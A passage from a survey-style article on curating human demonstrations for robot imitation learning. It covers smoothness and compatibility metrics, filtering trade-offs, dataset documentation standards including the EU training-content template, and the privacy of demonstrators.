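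Bedi acknowledges that the audit has limits. The simulator is very simple, each result averages three training runs, and the defects were partly chosen so that one kind would show up in the actions and the other only in the arm's path. That choice partly explains the failure to detect early release. The policy results for subtle defects are also noisy. Smoothness detected these defects no better than chance, yet filtering by it raised success from 55.3% to 70.0%, close to the 72.0% from clean data.

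#### Smoothness as a measure of time

In Bedi's follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), the clean demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while those with an early release ran to the limit of 500. Smoothness had a nearly perfect score of 0.98 for detecting early releases, mostly because it was measuring this difference in length. When Bedi cut every demonstration to 324 steps, the score fell to 0.45.

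The follow-up also reports that the best detector produced one of the worst policies, with a success rate of 13.3%. That result is hard to interpret because only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean and each filter kept 60, so even a perfect detector would have kept 44 defective ones.

Smoothness is also confounded with length in human recordings. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, applied SAL to robomimic's Can data. SAL ranked a better operator's demonstration above a worse operator's 95% of the time, but counting steps did so 96% of the time. Among demonstrations of 140 to 175 steps, SAL ranked the better operator's higher only 63% of the time, compared with 90% for average jerk, a much cruder measure. Only seven of the worse operators' demonstrations were in that range, but the pattern was similar on the Square data.

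This could also explain the gain on Transport, since filtering for low SAL scores may mostly select quick operators. Kulkarni and colleagues compared their Transport results with those from the full dataset, but not with those from the 50 shortest demonstrations, so they do not show that filtering for smoothness improves on filtering for speed.

Bassi also tested the measures on 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the Can task, all 150 steps long, of which 18.4% succeeded. A behavioural cloning policy trained on the half with the best TED scores succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 36.0% for one trained on a random half. In the failures that Bassi inspected, the arm hovered near one spot while the gripper opened and closed. TED tended to favour failures because such small movements stay close to a smooth curve, whereas a successful grasp requires a large movement that the curve fits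 less well.

Kulkarni and colleagues intend their measures for pools that contain only successes, so this test goes beyond the use they recommend. Bassi also had to rebuild TED from its published description. But the two audits together suggest that smoothness is at best useful for ranking demonstrations already known to be correct.

### Coaching people to give compatible demonstrations

Deleting a demonstration wastes the time someone spent recording it. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) instead tried to improve demonstrations as people gave them.

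In their real-world task, a robot arm carried a frying pan to a plate and slid a fried egg onto it. One operator recorded 15 demonstrations, always tilting the pan forward, and the resulting base policy succeeded in 60% of attempts. Four other people then each added five demonstrations without guidance. Some tilted the pan sideways, which is also a valid strategy. The retrained policies succeeded in only 30% of attempts on average, and one of them blended the two strategies, moving both sideways and forward before failing.

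#### Measuring compatibility

Gandhi and colleagues trained five networks on the first operator's demonstrations. The spread of the networks' predictions shows how unfamiliar a situation is. For a new action a in situation s, compatibility is

M = 1 − min[(π_base(s) − a)² / λ, 1] if novelty(s) < η, and M = 1 otherwise

Here π_base(s) is the action that the base policy predicts, novelty(s) is the spread, and λ and η are thresholds. On robomimic's Square task, λ was 0.4 and η was 0.05, so in a familiar situation, an action whose squared difference from the prediction is 0.1 scores 0.75, and one whose squared difference is 0.4 or more scores 0. In an unfamiliar situation, every action scores 1, because there is little in the base policy for it to contradict.

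Guided operators first watched five examples of the base operator's style. As they recorded demonstrations, an indicator showed green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. The system rejected a demonstration if more than 5% of its steps scored 0. It then replayed the three least compatible stretches alongside a similar demonstration from the base operator.

After the same four people received guidance, their demonstrations raised the egg policy's success rate to 85%. Everyone had first recorded demonstrations without guidance, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also ran two simulated tasks, placing a round nut on a peg and putting a hammer in a drawer. The table gives average success rates.

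| Task | Base policy | Unguided data added | Unguided data filtered, then added | Guided data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg | 60.0% | 30.0% | not reported | 85.0% |

Practice cannot explain the nut result, because the researchers randomly assigned 16 people to record demonstrations with or without guidance. Six of the eight guided people improved the base policy, compared with one of the eight unguided. Filtering the unguided data by compatibility helped much less than guidance did; a filter can remove conflicting actions but cannot replace them with useful ones.

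Guidance teaches people to match the first operator, whether or not that operator's way is best. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to pour cereal before milk and then steers everyone towards doing the same. If the first demonstrator rolls through stop signs, the guidance could flag a driver who stops fully as wrong. The first operator therefore has influence far out of proportion to their share of the data.

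#### Written feedback after each attempt

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* describes a Siemens system that gives operators feedback on each recording as soon as it ends. A vision-language model uses camera images to estimate how far the task has progressed and whether the operator has lost progress. A separate program checks for jerky movement, pauses, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and movements near the robot's limits. A language model then writes advice on what went wrong, when, and what to change. For example, it might tell the operator to hold an object by its end so that the robot's other hand has room to take it.

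In a test on 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of 72 successes. Feedback took about 43 seconds after a 50-second recording, or 20 seconds if the analysis began while the operator was still working. A human reviewer needed about 15 seconds.

Three novices then tried the system. On a task of passing an object from one hand to the other, the operator who received feedback succeeded in 87% of attempts, while the two without feedback succeeded in 67% and 53%. With so few people, differences in natural ability could explain these results. An attempt counted as a success if it had at most three errors, and the error counts appear to come from the same system that gave the advice, so the operator may partly have learned to satisfy its checks. The researchers did not train a policy on the recordings, so it is unknown whether the feedback would help a robot as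 Gandhi and colleagues' guidance did.

### What selection removes

Filtering makes the remaining demonstrations more consistent but leaves the policy less to learn from. Kulkarni and colleagues express the trade-off as

error(k) ≈ σ²(k) + Cd / (kT)

where k is the number of demonstrations kept, T is their length, d is the complexity of the policy and C is a constant. The first term, σ²(k), is how much the kept actions disagree in the same situation. A stricter filter reduces this disagreement but increases the second term, so the best choice may be somewhere in between.

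In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off while training policies for a new simulator. They combined 500 peg-insertion demonstrations from that simulator with a selection from 3,000 recorded in another one. Using all 3,000 gave a success rate of about 63%. Keeping only the best half, as ranked by CUPID's method, raised it to 70.9%, but keeping only the best 5% lowered it to 53.8%.

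Strict filtering hurts performance partly because it keeps redundant demonstrations. The highest-ranked ones may all help with the same part of the task, while a lower-ranked one may be the only example of something else. Zhu and colleagues' method, TUCO, therefore chooses demonstrations one at a time and favors those whose effects differ from those of the demonstrations already chosen. Across three tasks, TUCO's success rate averaged 3.0 points higher than CUPID's when the methods kept a quarter of the demonstrations or fewer. On robomimic's Square data, TUCO beat CUPID by 14.2 points when both removed half of the demonstrations.

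Selecting individual steps narrows the data even more. When Lee and colleagues tried this, their selection included too many grasping moments and left out reaching movements and alternative strategies. Selecting whole demonstrations gave better policies, although it keeps the bad parts of good demonstrations.

#### Recoveries from mistakes

Filtering is especially likely to remove recoveries from mistakes, because they look unusual and often follow a clumsy movement. An outlier detector cannot easily distinguish a rare recovery from a rare error. The compatibility measure partly protects recoveries by accepting any action in an unfamiliar situation.

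In one of Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, four operators took over the nut task only when the robot was stuck or making a mistake, instead of demonstrating it from scratch. The policies retrained on their corrections succeeded in an average of 25.7% of attempts, up from 13.3% for the base policy. The average was the same with and without guidance, whereas complete demonstrations from unguided people had made the same base policy worse. Corrections may conflict less with the base policy because they mostly cover situations that it handles badly.

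#### Different learners need different data

The same filter can help one learner and do nothing for another, or even harm it. Bassi trained two kinds of policy on the same selections from the machine-generated Can data:

| Demonstrations kept | Behavioural cloning | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 36.0% | 11.6% |
| Half with the least jerk | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Half with the best TED scores | 24.0% | 9.2% |
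| Successes only | 89.2% | 54.4% |

Choosing the least jerky half nearly doubled the diffusion policy's success rate but did not clearly change the other policy's. The diffusion policies did unusually badly overall, possibly because of how the experiment represented actions, so the benefit may not apply to better-tuned ones.

In Gandhi and colleagues' hammer task, which operator's demonstrations were most useful seemed to depend on the type of network being trained. Adding one person's five demonstrations cut the standard networks' success rate from 24.7% to 8.0%, while the recurrent networks' rate rose from 43.3% to 48.0%. Another person's demonstrations raised the standard networks' rate to 38.0% and lowered the recurrent networks' to 30.0%. The recurrent networks' results varied widely between training runs, so the reversal is uncertain. If it is real, a team that changes its learning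 algorithm should also reconsider the demonstrations it has thrown away.

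## Recording who the demonstrators were

A team can reconsider an operator's discarded demonstrations only if it knows which ones that operator recorded. Methods such as ILEED and LEOS-IL also need to know who recorded each demonstration. This information is easy to lose because a robot's log contains joint angles and camera images, but not the operator's identity unless someone adds it.

### The main documentation proposals

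Researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing datasets. The best-known ones cover language data, datasets in general and paid labelling, so they only partly fit imitation learning.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a description of the people behind it. The paper distinguishes speakers, who produce the language, whether spoken or written, from annotators, who label it, so a contractor who writes example answers for a chatbot is a speaker. The description covers both groups' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. It also includes the number of speakers, but it covers relevant training only for annotators. Leaving out speakers' training makes sense for ordinary conversation, where no speaker is more qualified than another, but for a robot operator,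 training is probably more useful to know than age.

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) describe the current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. This version still includes the question about training only for annotators but adds speakers' proficiency in the language. It also separates found text, which people wrote for their own purposes, from elicited text, which they wrote for the dataset. Customers' driving and paid operators' driving differ in much the same way. If a program wrote all the text, the guide recommends describing the people whose writing trained that program, if they are known. This would cover cases like DeepSeek's R1, in which a few annotators' style reached the final model through text that another model wrote.

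In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) propose documenting each dataset as the electronics industry documents each component, with a sheet describing its characteristics. They ask who collected the data, how much those people were paid, and what equipment and software they used. If the data relates to people, they also ask whether those people consented to its collection and use, and whether they can later revoke that consent. Both sets of questions usually apply to paid demonstrators, because they record their own behaviour. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the dataset makes relationships between its entries explicit, such as film ratings or social network links. This question could also cover two demonstrations by the same person.

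*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) contains questions written for people who commission labels. Many apply unchanged to demonstrators, such as those about the exact instructions, the pay and whether workers can withdraw their data. The instructions matter because they can create shared habits, as OpenAssistant's guidelines did among volunteers who had never met.

Their questions about disagreement are harder to transfer because two demonstrators may never face the same situation, whereas several labellers usually judge the same item. A developer could solve this by having everyone record a few demonstrations from identical starting positions. One of the robomimic datasets has 100 pairs of recordings, each pair with the same starting position, but it can't show how people differ because the same person made both recordings in each pair, one of them a deliberate failure.

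### The EU's template

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, so it has to cover contractors' demonstrations.

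Those demonstrations would probably belong under "other sources of data", where the examples include datasets that people labelled for the developer. The developer ticks a box and describes the data. Another field covers national, regional or demographic features of the training data, but only where this information is readily available, relevant and feasible to provide. It might therefore be enough to state in one sentence that paid contractors wrote example answers.

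The table compares the template with the three proposals, using the 2018 version of data statements.

| Information | Data statements | Datasheets | CrowdWorkSheets | EU template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Yes, for speakers | No | No | No |
| Each person's share of the data | No | No | No | No |
| Relevant training | Annotators only | No | Partly | No |
| Demographic background | Yes | If the dataset identifies groups | Totals, if available | If readily available |
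| Pay | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact instructions | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Equipment or platform | For audio and video | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right to withdraw data | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code linking each entry to a person | No | Partly | No | No |

None of the four has a question about each demonstrator's share of the training steps, even though the shares determine whose habits a policy learns. Gebru and colleagues advise against automating datasheets, because filling them in by hand makes people think about their choices. Shares are a reasonable exception, since a program can count each demonstrator's steps more reliably than a person can estimate them.

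The template's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The European Commission also wants the summaries to help other companies assess how diverse the data is and to help researchers evaluate a model's limitations. The template's questions about hired contributors do little to serve either of these last two aims.

Compliance began slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission could not impose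 fines until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on up to 242 points. Three of the documents scored 100% for transparency on synthetic and other data, the part that would include contractors' demonstrations. The grades measure how well a developer completed the template, so a developer can get full marks without disclosing how many people it hired or what it told them to do.

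### What datasets disclose

Some developers publish more than the template requires, but what they publish varies. OpenAssistant reports the number of contributors and includes their written guidelines, but its information about age and gender comes from a survey of about 2% of the pool. OpenAI also relied on a voluntary survey for the backgrounds of InstructGPT's contractors. HelpSteer3-Preference includes a table of annotators' countries, but it describes raters rather than demonstrators.

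MNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA came with a code identifying each example's writer, so Geva and colleagues could measure each writer's share of the examples. In robotics, AgiBot published hourly output for six operators over several weeks, which covers a tiny part of its data collection.

#### A record for robomimic

The robomimic data is a useful test of what such a record should contain, because so many conclusions about operator skill rest on demonstrations from six people. The table gives a record for robomimic's multi-operator data, compiled from the project's dataset page, the original paper and later analysis.

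| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Six | Dataset page |
| Share of demonstrations | 50 per person per task | Dataset page |
| Share of training steps | 66% from the worse pair when pooled equally with the better pair on Square | Guo and colleagues |
| Skill | Two "worse", two "okay", two "better" | Dataset page |
| Basis for the skill labels | | Missing from the page |
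| Equipment | RoboTurk, a teleoperation platform, with smartphones as controllers | Dataset page and paper |
| Demonstrations kept | Successes only | Dataset page |
| Failed attempts per person | | Missing from the page |
| Who recorded each demonstration | Recoverable, since Guo and colleagues trained on single operators | Later analysis |
| Dates and earlier practice | | Missing from the page |
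| Location, pay and instructions | | Missing from the page |
| Age and other background | | Missing from the page |
| Consent and right to withdraw | | Missing from the page |

How the researchers assigned the skill labels affects how to interpret every comparison between the groups. If they sorted operators by experience before recording began, the worse group's slower demonstrations are evidence about the effect of experience, but if they sorted by how well the recordings turned out, that group is slower partly because of how the researchers chose it.

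Recording failed attempts would help too. In their LEGO-stacking study, Hausdörfer and colleagues used failed attempts to show that the operators' success rates could not explain the difference between the policies trained on their demonstrations.

The entry for shares also doesn't fit every task. The page gives 50 demonstrations per operator and 300 in total for each dataset, but Transport needed two people per demonstration. If each of the six people had taken part in only 50, there would be 150 demonstrations, so either each person took part in about 100 on average or each "operator" is a pair of people.

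It is also unclear from the page whether the "proficient" operator, who separately recorded 200 demonstrations per task, is one of the two "better" operators. If the same person contributed to both datasets, comparisons between them would mean something different. Giving each operator the same code across datasets would show whether this happened without revealing anyone's name.

### What a code for each person makes possible

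An identifier such as "operator 4" on every demonstration lets a developer compare people within a group. Guo and colleagues used these identifiers to tell apart the two robomimic operators labeled "worse."

The code also lets a developer correct the shares. If person i recorded nᵢ steps and should have a share vᵢ of the training data, each of that person's steps gets the weight

weight = vᵢ / nᵢ

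In the earlier mug example, the slow operator recorded three times as many steps as the fast one, so each of the fast operator's steps needs three times the weight to give the two equal shares overall. Their shares in a particular situation can still be unequal, and the slow operator could still supply every step next to a fallen mug. Reweighting also does only a limited amount to correct inconsistency between people, since Guo and colleagues found that mixing operators still hurt performance when they drew every demonstration equally often.

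A third use is testing on people who were absent from training. A random split usually puts the same person's demonstrations in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by learning that person's habits. Holding out all of a person's demonstrations for testing, as Geva and colleagues did, removes this advantage.

For a robot, the result is harder to interpret. A policy may predict a new operator's movements badly because that operator grasps mugs by the rim, which doesn't mean that either the policy or the operator is bad at the task. A developer can also retrain the policy with each operator left out in turn and compare success rates on the task. With six operators, that takes only six extra training conditions, although each needs several runs to separate the operator's effect from chance.

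Codes also help the developer find and remove an operator's demonstrations if that person withdraws consent.

An operator code is more useful when recorded with the date and the equipment used. Operators can improve so much within weeks that "operator 4" may demonstrate very differently in May than in March.

### Background or past behaviour

Codes capture what each person did, while most questions in data statements concern who each person is. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the two kinds of information predict people's judgements. It combined five datasets in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment.

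The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to predict the rating a particular person would give. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both. They trained each version 30 times on each dataset.

They first tested the models on new texts rated by people who also appeared in the training data. Background information improved the predictions a little, identification numbers improved them much more, and using both was not substantially better than using the numbers alone. When they tested the models on people absent from the training data, background information hardly helped, and identification numbers could not help because those numbers were not in the training data.

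The reason seems to be that an unusual background can identify a single person. Of the 261 people who rated intimacy, 16 were college-educated white women aged 18 to 24, but only one was a college-educated multiracial man aged 40 to 44. A model can learn that one man's rating habits from his profile. Background information helped mainly with people who had unique profiles and gave no consistent gain for people with common ones, so the model had learned about individuals and very little about groups.

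All the raters were in the United States, and the study covered only four characteristics. The evidence is also mixed, since Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found background more useful than identification numbers. Findings about ratings also may not apply to demonstrations, since age may predict how someone types or steers better than it predicts whether they find an email polite.

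#### Why the pool's background can still matter

Knowing a characteristic of demonstrators may not help predict what each one does, but the characteristic can still affect what a policy learns. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of writers from two countries, and 65% of writers from the first begin their answers with a greeting, compared with 55% from the second. The best guess for any writer is that they greet, which is right 60% of the time, and knowing their country doesn't improve that accuracy. But a policy that accurately imitated only the first group would greet users 65% of the time, and one that imitated only the second would do so 55% of the time.

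Researchers also need to know demonstrators' backgrounds to check some explanations of an agent's behavior. They can't test whether chatbots got the word "delve" from Nigerian writers without knowing where the people who wrote the demonstrations learned English. For driving, the relevant fact is where the demonstrator drove, because the rules differ from place to place.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *From Bias to Positionality*, that "bias" means deviation from some standard, and that no such standard exists for most of what a language model writes. They think it is more informative to describe the position a model's output reflects, which depends on its training text, its raters and its developers' choices. If they are right, a developer should describe its contractors even when it has no reason to think them unrepresentative. But their argument is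 philosophical and does not show how much the contractors' backgrounds affect the model.

The most relevant part of a demonstrator's background may be experience with the task rather than demographics. Díaz and colleagues describe a study in which people in Chicago with ties to the community labelled images from gang-involved young people's tweets very differently from trained social work graduate students. They also cite a case in which medical experts were more likely than other people to wrongly mark a medical relationship as present in a text, because they already knew the relationship was true. Robot operators who know where the block is create a similar problem.

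A developer with limited time should therefore start by recording a code for each person, along with dates, equipment, instructions and failed attempts. These are easy to record at the time and hard to reconstruct later. Relevant experience comes next, preferably in hours of practice instead of labels such as "okay". Location is worth recording where conventions differ, as is language background when the demonstrations are text. Age and gender are less worth recording for a robot arm, unless the developer has a particular reason to expect an effect.

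### Privacy and monitoring

Rare demographic profiles helped Orlikowski and colleagues' model identify individuals, and could also reveal a demonstrator's identity to coworkers. The study's categories for age, gender, race and education allow more than 1,000 combinations, so many people in a pool of a few hundred will have a unique profile. In a pool of six, almost any detail could identify someone, especially to others in the same laboratory.

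McMillan-Major and Bender recommend reporting demographic information for the whole dataset, without attaching it to individuals, and giving ranges when the pool is small. A developer can do this and still label each demonstration with a code for the person who recorded it, as long as the demographic summary is published separately and does not mention the codes. Outsiders can then reweight the data and hold out particular people's demonstrations, but they cannot test whether background affects behaviour. The developer could run those tests itself and publish the results.

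Replacing demonstrators' names with codes does not make them fully anonymous. Geva and colleagues' model could often identify a dataset's most prolific writers from their text alone. Someone with other samples of a person's writing might be able to match that person to a code, and distinctive movements may make people identifiable in the same way.

The employer poses a different risk because it usually knows who the demonstrators are. It can use records of which demonstrations help a policy to rank the workers who made them. Workers may have little power to object. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers reported having work rejected or going unpaid, and note that unclear instructions often cause rejections.

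Skill estimates are a poor basis for ranking workers, because someone who uses an unusual but better method can score low. An operator may also look slow only because the video lags.

One safeguard is to keep the list that links codes to names away from the managers who set pay and assign shifts. Deleting the list would protect workers better, but then nobody could find a worker's demonstrations if that worker asked to withdraw them.
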